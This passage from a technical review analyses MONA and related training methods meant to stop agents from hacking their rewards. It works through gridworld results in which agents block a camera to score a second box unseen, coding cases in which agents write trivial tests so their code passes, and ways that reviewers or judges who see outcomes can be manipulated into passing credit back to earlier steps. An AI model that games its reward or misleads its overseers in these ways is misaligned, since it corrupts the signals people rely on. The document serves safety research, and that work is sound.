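If the agent moves one cell at a time, the intended solution of pushing in a single box takes four moves from the best starting position, while the full hack takes at least eleven. An agent that counts only the next few steps of reward therefore doesn't count the reward for the second box when it decides whether to block the camera.

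### Horizon, noise and missing approval

To simulate an overseer with foresight, Farquhar and colleagues used value iteration to find the best policy under the intended reward. This policy always pushes in exactly one box. They added random noise with standard deviation ε to the policy's value function, to represent an overseer's mistakes, and used the result as approval. The agent trained on the observed reward plus this approval.

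With exact approval (ε = 0), the fully myopic agent behaved as intended, and hacking became more common as the horizon grew. With noisier approval, the myopic agent became less reliable, and agents needed a longer horizon to perform well. Even with a lot of noise, some horizon gave strong performance without hacking. The researchers could identify that horizon because they knew which episodes were hacks, but a developer worried about undetected hacks would not have that information.

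The noise is so harmful because the useful differences in approval are small. Moving one step closer to the goal raises the value of the state by only 0.01. The noise is also fixed in the approval function, so it doesn't average out over training. At ε = 0.9, the highest level in one of the comparisons, it almost completely hides which moves make progress.

In another test in this environment, the researchers set approval to zero everywhere. The agents then needed a longer horizon to solve the task at all, but they avoided hacking better than agents with very noisy approval did.

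The results also suggest that the program did not add approval in every round of value iteration, although the written algorithm appears to. If it had, an agent that looked ten steps ahead could have collected about 9 by waiting near the hole, where exact approval was about 0.9 per step. That is far more than the hack is worth, so the agent would have waited forever. In the results, the long-horizon agents hacked instead.

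Larger grids made both the intended behavior and the hack harder to learn, without changing the overall pattern. Farquhar and colleagues also made the hack harder separately, by using four partly see-through boxes and requiring one, two or three of them to block the camera. The more boxes the hack needed, the longer the horizon could be before agents learned it. Developers could use this to choose a horizon only if they knew the length of the shortest hack, so the researchers recommend a conservative guess.

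### Starting from a policy that already hacks

MONA could prevent hacking by keeping the agent from ever trying the hack or by not rewarding the steps that lead to it. To test which explanation holds, Farquhar and colleagues started training from a policy that always hacked. The agent was a neural network trained with PPO, and the approval it received was exact.

MONA removed the hack and taught the agent to push in one box, which took about as many steps as learning this from scratch. The paper shows the best of three trials, chosen by observed reward, and reports that the other two looked similar. Because this agent began by hacking in every episode, a lack of exploration can't explain the change.

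The result depends on the approval being right. With exact approval, each step that prepares for the hack scores lower than an available alternative, so training discourages it. An approver that had learned to score these steps highly would reinforce them.

### Whose reward and whose policy

A value estimate can be safe. The approval in Camera Dropbox is a value function, like the one in Theorem C.3, but it leads to the intended behavior because it is based on the intended reward and a policy that pursues that reward.

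A position from the middle of an episode shows how much depends on each part. One box is two cells from the hole and blocks the camera. The other is directly above the hole, with the agent behind it. The agent can push this second box in unseen, leaving 40 steps in the episode, or walk around to the blocking box and push that one in within view of the camera, which takes seven moves in all. The table gives the score of the first move for each choice, which is the reward for that move plus the value of the state it leads to, assuming that only boxes block the camera.

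| Reward in the value function | Policy it assumes for later steps | Push the box in unseen | Walk toward the other box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed | Hacks | 1.93 | 1.91 |
| Observed | Behaves as intended | 0.59 | 0.93 |
| Intended | Behaves as intended | 0.59 | 0.93 |
| Intended | Hacks | −0.07 | −0.09 |

The first row is the case in Theorem C.3, and the third is the approval that Farquhar and colleagues used. In the second row, the value function uses the flawed reward but gives the intended move a higher value, because a well-behaved policy would not collect the second box and would lose 0.40 in reward waiting out the remaining 40 steps. In the fourth row, the value function uses the right reward but gives the hack a higher value, because it is calculated for an agent that will hack either way, so walking toward the other box only wastes two moves.

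In this position, the continuation policy matters more than the reward. The reward still matters indirectly because it determines which policy the agent learns, and if developers refit a scorer to the agent's own behavior, its scores will come to reflect that policy. In other positions, the reward matters directly. Once one box has gone into the hole unseen and the second is one push away, a value function can help only by discouraging the agent from reaching that position.

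If an agent gets there, approval as the paper defines it will not stop it from pushing in the second box. That push earns an observed reward of 1, and the episode is then effectively over, so no later states count against it. The intended reward would subtract 1, but it enters the training signal only through the values of later states. The last push is a single-step hack, and MONA protects against it by making the earlier moves unattractive.

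Noise can undo that protection. In the same position, the intended move leads by 0.34 in the third row. With ε = 0.9, independent errors on the two next states would reverse their order about 39 percent of the time.

### An approver learned from trajectories

Farquhar and colleagues could compute approval exactly because they had written the intended reward. A real overseer would have to learn what to approve of from examples. In March 2026, Heath tried learning approval this way in the Camera Dropbox gridworld.

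Heath took individual moves from recorded trajectories and fitted two logistic classifiers, which are simple models that turn a weighted sum of features into a probability. From the time step t, the state s and the action a, one classifier predicts whether the trajectory shows the intended behavior and the other whether it shows the hack. Approval is the difference between the two probabilities:

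$$r^A(t,s,a)=P(\text{intended}\mid t,s,a)-P(\text{hacked}\mid t,s,a)$$

In training, this score replaces the environment's reward.

The formula defines a value estimate. We can label a trajectory 1 if it shows the intended behavior, −1 if it shows the hack and 0 if it shows neither. If the classifiers are accurate, the approval for a move is the average of these labels over the recorded policy's continuations from that move. Math-Shepherd's soft labels work the same way, but Heath's labels also mark hacks. Under MONA's rule, this approval depends on observed consequences, although the consequences come from recorded trajectories and the labels describe what the designers wanted.

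The table compares the labels with the two rewards, leaving out the cost of each step.

| How the trajectory ends | Observed reward | Intended reward | Heath's label |
|---|---|---|---|
| One box, seen by the camera | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Both boxes, camera blocked | 2 | 0 | −1 |
| No box | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The labels penalize the hack more than the intended reward does. A completed hack gets the lowest label, but the intended reward scores it no lower than a failure.

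Heath wrote code for five kinds of approval: exact, noisy, deliberately misspecified, learned, and learned with calibration, which adjusts the predicted probabilities to match observed frequencies. The planned comparisons used horizons of one and four steps, 512 or 2,048 examples for the classifiers, and 768, 1,536 or 3,072 training steps. The best run with calibrated approval used a horizon of one, 512 examples and 1,536 training steps.

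| Training | Hacked | Behaved as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning (released reference data) | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with exact approval (released reference data) | 0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with the best learned approver (Heath's run) | 0% | 11.9% |

Heath calculated the first two rows from data published with the original code, and they confirm the contrast that Farquhar and colleagues reported. The third row is the new result. Heath saw no return to frequent hacking in any run with a learned approver, and concludes that the main difficulty now is building learned approvers with enough foresight to be useful.

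### Why zero hacking is weak evidence

An agent that has learned very little can't carry out a long hack. Heath's best agent did neither the intended behavior nor the hack in about 88 percent of episodes. If each of those failures ran to the 50-step limit and returned −0.50, the agent's average intended return of −0.363 implies that its successful episodes took about 35 steps on average. A good agent would need far fewer from many starting positions, so this agent seems to have been wandering rather than following a plan.

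An agent this weak would rarely complete the hack, regardless of what the approver rewarded. If it had an independent 12 percent chance of getting each box in, it would get both in about 1.4 percent of the time. Having to block the camera first would make the hack even rarer.

The training budgets explain much of this. The reference agents trained for about a million steps, roughly 650 times as many as Heath's best run. If each training step is one move, the best run's 1,536 steps amount to about 31 full-length episodes, and even Heath's largest budget amounts to only about 61. The classifiers also had little data, with those in the best run learning from 512 examples. An agent and two boxes can be placed on 16 cells in 1,680 ways, and each placement can occur at up to 50 time steps, which makes 84,000 combinations before counting the choice of move.

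Heath acknowledges that the lack of hacking may come from too little training, and that the classifiers may have been too weak to teach any coherent behavior. Most configurations used a single random seed. The 11.9 percent is the best of several configurations, so some of it may be luck.

A comparison at the same budget would help to separate these explanations. If ordinary reinforcement learning also produced no hacks after 1,536 steps, the budget rather than the approver would explain the zero. If exact approval also produced the intended behavior only about 12 percent of the time, the learned classifiers would not explain the low success rate. Heath reports neither result, so the gap between 11.9 and 99.9 percent mixes the effect of learned approval with that of the budget. It also includes the effects of using a different network design and rescaling the rewards during training.

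### Labels that already identify the hack

A longer run could show whether the agent learns the task, but the labels would still make the test easier than the problem MONA is meant to solve, which is preventing hacks that the overseer can't detect. Heath's classifiers learned from trajectories already labeled as intended behavior or hacks. Labeling is easy in a gridworld because the program tracks the position of every box. An overseer who could label real trajectories as reliably could give the hacks a low reward, and ordinary reinforcement learning then wouldn't reinforce them.

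Imperfect labels would be a fairer test. Suppose the overseer catches only a tenth of the hacks and marks the rest as intended. Completed hacks then average 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, compared with 1 for intended behavior. The intended result still scores higher when both results are equally likely. But suppose one move gives the recorded policy a 50 percent chance of hacking, another gives it a 30 percent chance of behaving as intended, and both otherwise fail. The first move scores 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 and the second scores 0.3, so the one-step learner would set up the hack. With perfect labels, the first move would score −0.5.

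An overseer who catches no hacks is even less useful. If the labels record only whether the agent's behavior looked acceptable to the overseer, a completed hack gets the same label as honest work. If the overseer uses the observed return instead, the hack's label is twice as high as the label for honest work.

### The missing experiment

A more informative experiment would fit the approver to the observed return, without labels for hacks, and train a one-step agent on its scores for about a million steps. The recorded trajectories would have to include some hacks, or the approver could not learn that the second box gives reward. Ordinary training and exact approval would need to run in the same program for the same number of steps, with several seeds each.

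The result would probably depend on who produced the trajectories. Suppose that after a box has gone in unseen with 40 steps left, the recorded policy gets the second box in with probability q, taking 20 more steps when it succeeds. The observed value of that state is

$$q(1-0.20)-(1-q)(0.40)=1.2q-0.40$$

If the camera sees the first box instead, the episode ends and the remaining value is zero. An approver fitted to the observed return therefore favors scoring unseen only if q is above one third. A random policy would almost certainly have a lower q, so training on its trajectories might produce a safe approver even though the reward is flawed. Trajectories from agents that already hack would put q close to 1 and the value close to 0.8. Refitting the approver as the agent improves could therefore turn a safe approver into one that favors scoring unseen.

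The experiment should therefore vary the source of the data as well as the budget. It could compare random trajectories, a mixture with some hacks, and trajectories from the agent's own latest policy. The number of training steps also matters because a longer run gives the agent more chances to exploit mistakes in the classifiers, as agents did with process reward models in math. Exploiting those mistakes could lead to useless behavior even if the agent never hacks the original reward.

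The closest full-length evidence comes from Opryshko and colleagues, who filtered training data using value estimates. They learned these estimates from the observed reward on data without hacks. For the gridworlds, they collected this data in copies of the environment with the opportunity to hack removed. For the robot tasks, data from random behavior was enough, because that behavior was unlikely to trigger the faults. Neither source contained information about the intended reward in situations where it differed from the observed one.

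This resembles the second row of the earlier table, where a flawed reward does no harm as long as the continuation policy behaves well. To build such an approver, developers must already know what the hack is so that they can remove the opportunity for it from a copy of the task. In a task about watering tomatoes, where stepping on a bucket makes every tomato look watered, the simulated attempts also had to track which tomatoes were really watered for the method to work. The filtered agents had a long horizon, so these results do not show how a one-step learner would respond if it received the same estimates as approval.

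Heath left runs at the original training budget for future work, noting that more training might produce either a capable agent or new hacking. No later study appears to have done those runs or trained the approver on the observed reward.

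## Reviewers who read the whole trajectory before scoring its steps

In 2020 Rohin Shah, later the senior author of the MONA paper, suggested that a human approver could read a complete attempt and then score each action in it. Training would still be myopic, but the approver would no longer have to guess what an action led to. The AI safety researcher Richard Ngo replied that scoring actions this way would bring back the incentives that myopic training is meant to remove.

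### The exchange between Ngo and Shah

Ngo had published an essay against myopic training. One of Ngo's main objections was that an approver who scores an action immediately has to foresee every way it might help, and so has to understand the task better than the agent does. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the designers only have to recognize a good result. AlphaGo, for example, learned from a simple rule for deciding who had won. Ngo estimated that it would have taken years or decades longer to develop if its developers had first needed to understand the merits of each move.

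Shah replied in the comments that a trainer can collect a full trajectory, show the approver what happened, and then ask for a separate score for each action. The delay changes little, because most deep reinforcement learning algorithms already wait until a trajectory is over before they use any rewards.

Ngo then described how this could fail. Suppose the agent's first n actions together mislead the reviewer into thinking the next state is wonderful. A reviewer who has read that far will approve all n actions for leading there, and training will reinforce all of them. Ordinary reinforcement learning would do the same if the reviewer gave a single large reward at the end. Myopic training stops the algorithm from doing credit assignment (deciding which actions deserve credit for a result) across steps, but here the reviewer does it instead.

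A short calculation supports Ngo's point. Let g_t be the part of the score that the reviewer would have given action a_t without seeing the ending, and let W be the reviewer's opinion of the ending. If the reviewer adds a fraction c of W to every score, the expected policy gradient update is

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \nabla\log\pi(a_t\mid s_t)\,(g_t+cW)\Big]=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \nabla\log\pi(a_t\mid s_t)\,g_t\Big]+c\,\nabla\,\mathbb{E}[W]$$

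The last term is c times the ordinary full-horizon gradient for W, so the agent learns, over any number of steps, to produce endings the reviewer likes, even though each action trains only on its own score.

Shah agreed that if the worry is manipulation that takes N actions, someone should evaluate the trajectory before it reaches N actions. But rewards also fail in other ways. In a boat-racing game, an agent went in circles collecting points instead of finishing the race, and Shah thought a person scoring its actions would not have approved of the circling. Ngo answered that a supervisor who can notice bad behavior during myopic training could also notice it during ordinary training.

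In the coding example, suppose a reviewer reads the tests, the code and the share of tests passed. If the reviewer recognizes the hack, both steps get zero. Otherwise the reviewer adds the full code reward to the approval for the tests, for a total of 1.8 with trivial tests and 1.4 with thorough ones. If the reviewer catches a fraction p of the hacks, trivial tests average 1.8(1 − p), so thorough tests score higher once p exceeds about 22 percent. Reading the ending is therefore safe if the reviewer catches enough hacks, but ordinary reinforcement learning with the same reviewer becomes safe at the same threshold. A reviewer who saw only the tests would prefer the thorough ones without catching any hacks.

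After the discussion, Ngo revised the essay to give Shah's suggestion its own name, semi-myopia. The training algorithm is myopic, but the evaluations use the actual consequences of actions. Ngo's example is an agent that sends an email. A myopic approver must decide immediately whether sending it was a good idea. In ordinary training, the supervisor can give no reward at first and wait for the reply, and the algorithm passes the later reward back to the email. A semi-myopic approver waits for the reply and then scores the email directly. Ngo considered this an interesting direction that would recover some of the lost performance but be more open to manipulation.

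Shah, Farquhar and colleagues later largely adopted Ngo's view on this point. Their paper ranks ways of constructing approval by safety. The lowest-ranked uses an overseer who plays out the full trajectory in the real environment, observes the final reward and repeats the calculations of ordinary reinforcement learning. They see no benefit in that arrangement. A reviewer who reads the trajectory but judges each step independently depends less on the outcome, but nobody has measured how much protection remains. In 2026, Heath still treated how far approval may depend on outcomes as an open problem.

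### Turning approval into reward

Ngo also made a broader argument, that for any approval signal there is a reward signal that teaches the same behavior. Let M(s, a) be the approval for action a in state s. Define the reward for moving from s to s′ as

$$R(s,a,s')=M(s,a)-\gamma\max_{a'}M(s',a')$$

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the optimal action value Q* satisfies

$$Q^*(s,a)=\mathbb{E}\big[R(s,a,s')+\gamma\max_{a'}Q^*(s',a')\big]$$

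Substituting M for Q* cancels the two maximum terms and leaves M(s, a) on both sides. So M is the optimal action value for R, and an agent that maximizes R over the whole task chooses the same actions as one that maximizes M at each step.

In the coding example, suppose the best available code has an approval of 0.5 after thorough tests and 1.0 after trivial ones. Without discounting, the converted reward is 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 for thorough tests and 0.8 − 1.0 = −0.2 for trivial ones. Adding the code's approval brings the totals to 0.9 with thorough tests and 0.8 with trivial ones. The conversion subtracts the reward the agent will collect later, which removes the advantage of trivial tests.

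Ngo concluded that myopic training has no inherent safety advantage. If approval equals the optimal action values of some reward, the myopic agent benefits from the same long-term planning as the ordinary one. Ngo acknowledged that the conversion can be hard to compute when there are too many actions to check, and that the equivalence assumes the agent can't tamper with the training process.

Shah accepted the mathematics but saw little reason to convert approval into reward, because credit assignment is already solved in an approval signal and the conversion makes the agent solve it again. Shah thought the safety benefit came from the kind of signal people write down in practice. Small errors in a reward can create an incentive for catastrophic behavior, while small errors in approval are unlikely to.

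Suppose a reward is 0.01 too high in a state where the agent can stay. With γ = 0.99, staying there forever is worth an extra 0.01/(1 − 0.99) = 1, a hundred times the error. An approval that is 0.01 too high for one action changes the myopic agent's choice only in that state, and only if another action was less than 0.01 better. Converting the approval to reward preserves this property, because the error is added to the reward at one step and subtracted at the step before. Shah agreed that an ordinary agent trained on the converted signal would be no more dangerous.

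Ngo doubted that errors in approval would stay small. A reviewer's single misunderstanding can affect the scores of many actions, so a small error in judging can produce a large error in the approval signal. Another commenter had argued that a dangerous plan would need many roughly independent judgments to go wrong in the same direction. Ngo replied that the judgments are not independent, since each depends on the same expected result.

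Showing reviewers the ending makes their mistakes on different steps less independent, even if each score also becomes more accurate on average. Suppose a plan has five steps, and a reviewer wrongly approves each with a probability of 10 percent. If the mistakes are independent, the reviewer wrongly approves all five steps once in 100,000 attempts. If all five scores follow from the reviewer's opinion of the ending, and that opinion is wrong 10 percent of the time, the reviewer wrongly approves all five once in ten attempts.

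### Whether people can judge actions without judging consequences

By the end of the exchange, Shah thought the main disagreement was whether people can approve of an action in any way other than by estimating how good its consequences are. Ngo broadly agreed.

Ngo thought that for difficult tasks, approvers mostly can't judge an action without seeing its results. If an agent finds a new strategy, nobody knows the value of its individual actions. An approver would have to predict the results, judge how good they are and work backward to the action, and it would be easier to look at the actual results.

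Shah thought people mostly act on habits and rules of thumb, and predict consequences only when something is unfamiliar. Most people reject killing one person to save five others with that person's organs, and Shah doubted that they reach that judgment by comparing outcomes. Shah also expected the overseer to be more capable than the agent. In a debate, for example, a judge who hears one AI model's criticisms of another has more information than either model alone. Shah conceded that if the agent were more intelligent than the overseer, the overseer would probably have to focus on consequences.

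Ngo's essay adds that predicting consequences can itself expose the approver to manipulation. Suppose an agent writes a bestselling novel one paragraph at a time, and the whole book contains propaganda in favor of AI. To judge the first paragraph, the supervisor predicts the rest of the book and is influenced by the propaganda in that prediction. Ngo thought it unlikely that predictions could be precise enough for engineering and still too vague to persuade anyone. A supervisor who approves the first parts of a rocket, for example, must predict which nuts and bolts it will need months later.

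The evidence since then does not settle the matter. MONA worked in the test-writing experiment, where the approver judged tests by a standard, as Shah had in mind, without forecasting the agent's code. But that was an easy case, because programmers already know what makes a test correct. Farquhar and colleagues cite research showing that people's feedback to learning agents already contained foresight and could be modeled as an advantage function. People can therefore give forward-looking scores, but an advantage is an estimate of consequences, so the finding also fits Ngo's account. In 2020, Ngo had objected that studies of this kind use tasks where people know what the agent should do.

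### Showing the approver only the next state

Approvers can also see part of what follows an action. In the 2025 discussion of MONA, Shah advised showing the next state to a computer-use agent's overseer. The example was an agent that books a table at a restaurant. An inattentive overseer might approve a click on the "Menu" link, but the agent's next action should be to go back, and the overseer, who can see the earlier steps, should not immediately repeat the mistake. Shah expected such an agent to be somewhat inefficient but still useful, even if the overseer never saw the next state.

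Suppose, more generally, that the approver scores action a_t after seeing the next k states, s_{t+1} to s_{t+k}. Consider a hack that takes m actions, starting with a_t, and ends in a state s_{t+m} that the approver overrates. If m is at most k, that state is in view when the approver scores the first action, so the causal diagram contains the chain

$$a_t\rightarrow s_{t+1}\rightarrow\cdots\rightarrow s_{t+m}\rightarrow r^A_t$$

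By the test Everitt and colleagues proved, the agent has an incentive to control s_{t+m}, and training can reward all m actions for reaching it. If m is greater than k, the approver scores the first m − k actions before the overrated state comes into view, so that state raises the scores of only the last k actions. If a hack takes eleven moves and the approver sees four states ahead, the first seven moves of preparation get no credit for the result.

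Letting the approver see only the next state adds only hacks that a single action completes, which MONA does not prevent anyway. That state depends only on the agent's current action and the environment's response. If the approver sees two or more states ahead, it also sees the results of the agent's later actions. Training has shaped those actions using states still further ahead, so distant results can influence the score indirectly, as they do when an agent counts rewards over several steps.

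The argument depends on how much the agent does in one step. Shah also advised against steps as small as a single click and suggested each step could contain perhaps 100 such actions. The next state would then show the combined result of all 100, and a hack that takes 60 clicks would fit inside one step.

Reviewers can also remember what followed similar steps in the past. In the coding task, a reviewer who sees only the next state scores the tests before any code exists. But if the same reviewer also scores the code, they will soon notice that trivial tests lead to full marks. If they then approved trivial tests for this reason, they would be doing what a critic does in temporal-difference learning. Trainers could avoid this by assigning the tests and the code to different reviewers, but each would then know less about the task as a whole.

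### Undoing a step after seeing its result

A commenter in the 2025 discussion proposed letting the overseer see the result of an action and undo the action if it was a mistake. This limits damage during training when the action can be reversed, as with a wrong click, but doesn't help with an email that someone has already read.

Undoing an action leaks information about its outcome if the overseer lowers the action's score after seeing the result. This has the same effect as showing the approver the next state, so the argument about k states applies. If the overseer scores the action first, and the trainer keeps that score even when the overseer undoes the action, the result doesn't affect the score.

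Outcome information can also leak in, less obviously, if the trainer deletes undone steps from the training data. Suppose the overseer waits for the code, then undoes half of the thorough tests because the code failed them, but none of the trivial tests. A policy gradient without a baseline then weights each kind of test by its approval times the share that stays in the data. Thorough tests get 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 and trivial ones get 0.8, so the agent learns to write trivial tests even though nobody changed a score. Subtracting a baseline between 0.8 and 0.9 would restore the right order here, because the trivial tests would then have a negative weight. Keeping the undone steps avoids the problem for any baseline.

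### Outcome bias in human reviewers

A reviewer who knows how a trajectory ended may struggle to judge each step on its merits. In a 1988 study by Baron and Hershey, people rated the same decision more favorably when it had turned out well than when it had turned out badly, a tendency known as outcome bias.

The original study's first experiment had only 20 participants, each of whom rated decisions with both kinds of outcome. Aiyer and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, considered this too few to estimate the size of the effect realistically. They ran a preregistered online replication with 692 participants, each of whom rated only one kind of outcome, and found the bias again in the same direction. FORRT's catalog of replications, *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, lists this as the only replication of the study and counts it as successful.

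The newer design is closer to the situation of someone scoring an agent's steps, who normally sees one ending for each attempt and has no second version of the same steps that might reveal an inconsistency. However, participants in the experiments judged descriptions of decisions, not long sequences of actions by an AI system.

Even a weak bias could matter in training. Psychologists usually report an effect's size relative to how much individual ratings vary, but training averages over thousands of ratings, so the random variation largely cancels while a consistent bias remains. In the coding example, trivial tests tie with thorough ones once a full pass raises a reviewer's rating of the tests by just 0.2 compared with a complete failure.

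A perfectly rational reviewer would cause a similar leak. Suppose a reviewer doesn't understand an action and thinks it equally likely to be sound or unsound. Sound actions lead to a good result 90 percent of the time, and unsound ones 30 percent of the time. After a good result, the probability that the action was sound rises to

$$\frac{0.5\times0.9}{0.5\times0.9+0.5\times0.3}=0.75$$

The reviewer is right to raise the score, given those numbers. But a hack that reliably produces a good-looking result gets the same increase, so teaching reviewers to resist outcome bias would not solve the problem if the agent knows more than they do. Hiding the ending from reviewers would solve it, but would also withhold evidence that is often useful.

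### What human step annotators saw

Two large projects paid people to label the steps of math solutions, but showed them different information. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) used grade-school problems. Its annotators saw the problem, a reference solution and the model's complete solution, and marked the first step with a major mistake. A step had a major mistake if it stated something false or if the solver would have to undo the step to reach the right solution. The project produced 9,856 step labels for 1,560 solutions.

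In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) collected about 800,000 labels for 75,000 solutions to harder problems. Labelers rated each step as positive, negative or neutral, and a positive step had to be correct and make progress toward the solution. The researchers gave labelers the correct final answer, which they thought could help labelers clear up their own misunderstandings. They provided no reference solution because they wanted to avoid favoring one route to the answer.

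In the first phase, which supplied about 5 percent of the data, labelers rated several candidates for the next step before any continuation existed, and the solution then continued from one they had approved. In the second phase, a model wrote whole solutions in advance, and labelers stopped at the first step they rated negative.

Later projects gave similar information to language models that labeled steps. *VersaPRM* (2025) asked a model with 70 billion parameters to find the first mistake in each solution and included the correct answer in the prompt. *Step-KTO* (2025) gave a model the whole solution and told it to use the correct answer as a reference when judging each step.

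| Project | Labeler | Solution available for labeling | Reference information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uesato and colleagues | People | Complete | Full reference solution |
| Lightman and colleagues, phase 1 | People | Steps so far and candidates for the next | Correct final answer |
| Lightman and colleagues, phase 2 | People | Written in advance, labeled up to the first error | Correct final answer |
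| *VersaPRM* | Language model | Complete | Correct final answer |
| *Step-KTO* | Language model | Complete | Correct final answer |

A reference answer is fixed before the agent begins, so the agent's actions can't affect it and the agent has no incentive to control it. The agent's final answer, by contrast, depends on its earlier steps. An annotator with only the reference answer and the steps so far can check whether a step is on track. An annotator who also sees the end of the solution can tell whether the attempt succeeded, and this knowledge can influence the labels for earlier steps. Uesato and colleagues noted that a person who evaluates intermediate steps may judge them directly or defer to their results.

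Neither human project compared labels for the same steps with and without the ending, so the size of this influence is unknown. Uesato and colleagues report two suggestive observations. They at first asked annotators to correct the faulty step as well, but some corrections stayed too close to the reference solution even when the model had taken a different, valid approach. Annotators also agreed less about solutions with correct final answers. They agreed on the first mistake 92 percent of the time in the training data, which came from problems the model usually got wrong. When all the solutions had correct answers, they agreed 87 percent of the time on whether the whole solution was sound. That was only modestly better than chance (a kappa of 0.34, where 1 is perfect agreement). The researchers explain that mistakes are subtler when the answer is right. The two tasks also differed, so the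 gap is not evidence of outcome bias.

Outcome information also entered both projects in other ways. Lightman and colleagues chose solutions that their current scorer rated highly but that had wrong answers. Only 13 percent of the solutions in the second phase ended correctly, so an experienced labeler could expect a mistake before reading anything. Lightman and colleagues used the finished scorer only to select among solutions, so in their study the labels gave no agent an incentive to mislead anyone. Uesato and colleagues had so few human labels that they started their step scorer from a model already trained to predict whether final answers were correct.

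They also trained an agent in a way that resembles MONA, treating each step as a separate episode. For each step, they generated 96 candidates, kept the one the step scorer rated highest, and trained the agent to imitate it. The table compares this method with two that select complete solutions. All three agents started from the same fine-tuned model and used a scorer to choose their final answers.

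| How training selected solutions | Wrong final answers | Correct answers with a faulty step |
|---|---|---|
| Step by step, with the step scorer | 12.9% | 3.8% |
| Complete solutions, with a scorer trained on final answers | 12.7% | 3.4% |
| Complete solutions, by checking the final answer | 14.2% | 3.7% |

Scoring one step at a time had almost no downside here, but math is a favorable case. Scores from the model trained only on final answers matched the human step labels 85 percent of the time, compared with 77 percent for the final-answer labels it was trained on. Uesato and colleagues caution that wrong reasoning usually prevents a correct answer in math, while in other domains bad behavior can improve the measured result, as when an assistant manipulates users into reporting that they are satisfied.

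## Judges and teachers that are shown test results

Many developers who trained language-model agents in 2025 and 2026 showed the results to a second model so that it could work out which steps deserved credit. In some methods, a judge reads a finished run together with its result and scores each turn. Other methods use self-distillation, in which a copy of the model that has seen test output or a reference solution teaches a copy that has not.

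Both kinds of method try to improve on Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common policy gradient method without a critic. GRPO runs several attempts at the same task, scores each by how far its reward is above or below the group's average, and gives that score to every token in the attempt. This is crude for long tasks. In ALFWorld, a household text game, a typical run has about a dozen actions, and only two or three of them change anything important, according to *What and When to Distill* (Li, Lyu and colleagues, 2026). GRPO also learns nothing from a task on which every attempt fails, because every reward then equals the average.

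### A judge that reads the finished run

Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *CriticSearch*, trained agents to answer questions that require several searches of Wikipedia. For each question, the agent makes five attempts with up to four searches each, and a program compares the final answers with the correct one. A frozen language model then reads each whole attempt, along with the correct answer, and labels every turn Good or Bad. With g_t equal to 1 for a Good turn and 0 for a Bad one, the score that trains turn t is

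$$A_t=\alpha\,\frac{g_t}{\sum_u g_u+\varepsilon}+(1-\alpha)\,\frac{R-\text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}$$

R is the attempt's reward, the mean and standard deviation are those of the group, and the small constant ε prevents division by zero. A weight of α = 0.25 worked best.

The final result can affect an early turn's reward in three ways. The second term gives the final reward to every turn, as GRPO does. The labels in the first term come from a judge that is shown the later turns and the agent's final answer, so they can pass credit back to earlier turns, as Ngo described for human reviewers. Dividing by the number of Good turns also makes an early turn's score depend on later turns, since a Good first search scores about 1 if it is the only Good turn and 0.25 if there are four. The correct answer is the only part of the judge's prompt that the agent cannot influence.

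The outcome term can outweigh even a perfect judge's labels. In the coding example, suppose the agent writes thorough tests in half its attempts and gets a code reward of 0.5, and writes trivial tests in the other half and gets 1. The outcome term is −1 for thorough tests and 1 for trivial ones. Suppose the judge labels trivial tests Bad and everything else Good. With α = 0.25, thorough tests score 0.25 × 0.5 − 0.75 = −0.625 and trivial tests score 0.75. The agent learns to write trivial tests unless α is above 0.8.

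Freezing the judge also protects less than freezing a process reward model. In the earlier example of a helper function that returns the expected answers, a frozen completer gave the tests a low score because it rarely called the helper. But if the agent did call the helper, a frozen judge reads a run whose code passes every test, and may credit the step that set this up.

Zhang and colleagues report that a 7-billion-parameter agent averaged 35.3 percent exact-match accuracy on four question sets when trained with outcome reward alone, 36.6 percent with a judge that lacked the correct answer, and 38.4 percent with the full method. Training on outcomes alone collapsed after about 400 steps, while training with the judge kept improving. They did not compare the full method with a judge that sees only the turns so far, so the results do not show how much of the gain depends on hindsight.

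Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, pass late reward back more explicitly. They show the agent's own model the successful final state and ask how probable each earlier action now looks. An action's score is

$$Q_t=\rho_t\,\gamma^{T-t}R$$

where ρ_t is the action's probability in hindsight divided by the average for all actions in the run, within fixed limits. An action that looks 1.5 times as probable as average gets 1.5 times the discounted final reward. Added to the usual GRPO score, this raised a 7-billion-parameter agent's success from 77.6 to 91.4 percent on ALFWorld and from 66.1 to 73.8 percent on WebShop, a simulated shopping site.

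### A teacher that has seen the test output

Self-distillation needs no separate judge. The best-known version for code is Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), which Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*. One round works as follows:

1. The model, called the student, writes several programs for a problem x.
2. The environment runs tests on each program y and returns feedback f, such as a runtime error and the input that caused it.
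3. The trainer adds the feedback to the prompt, or a successful program from the same group, or both. The same model with this longer prompt is the teacher.
4. The teacher writes nothing new. It recalculates the probability of each token at every position in the student's program.
5. Training moves the student's probabilities toward the teacher's.

The loss adds up the differences between the two distributions, measured by the KL divergence:

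$$\mathcal L=\sum_t \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid x,f,y_{<t})\big)$$

Here y_{<t} is the program up to token t, and the trainer holds the teacher's side constant. The resulting update is a policy gradient in which each possible next token v has the advantage

$$A_t(v)=\log\frac{\pi(v\mid x,f,y_{<t})}{\pi(v\mid x,y_{<t})}$$

The test result enters through f in the numerator. A token scores above zero if the feedback makes it look more probable.

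An idealized case shows what kind of information this score contains. Suppose f is the message that the finished program passes, and the model updates its probabilities exactly by Bayes' rule. Then

$$A_t(y_t)=\log\frac{P(\text{pass}\mid x,y_{\le t})}{P(\text{pass}\mid x,y_{<t})}$$

so each token's score is the change in the log of the student's chance of passing. This is a logarithmic version of the progress scores that Setlur and colleagues used. Applied to the two-step coding example, with a 0.75 chance of passing before the agent writes its tests, the tokens of trivial tests would add up to log(1/0.75) ≈ 0.29 and those of thorough tests to log(0.5/0.75) ≈ −0.41. Real teachers only approximate this, and they often see an error message instead of a success.

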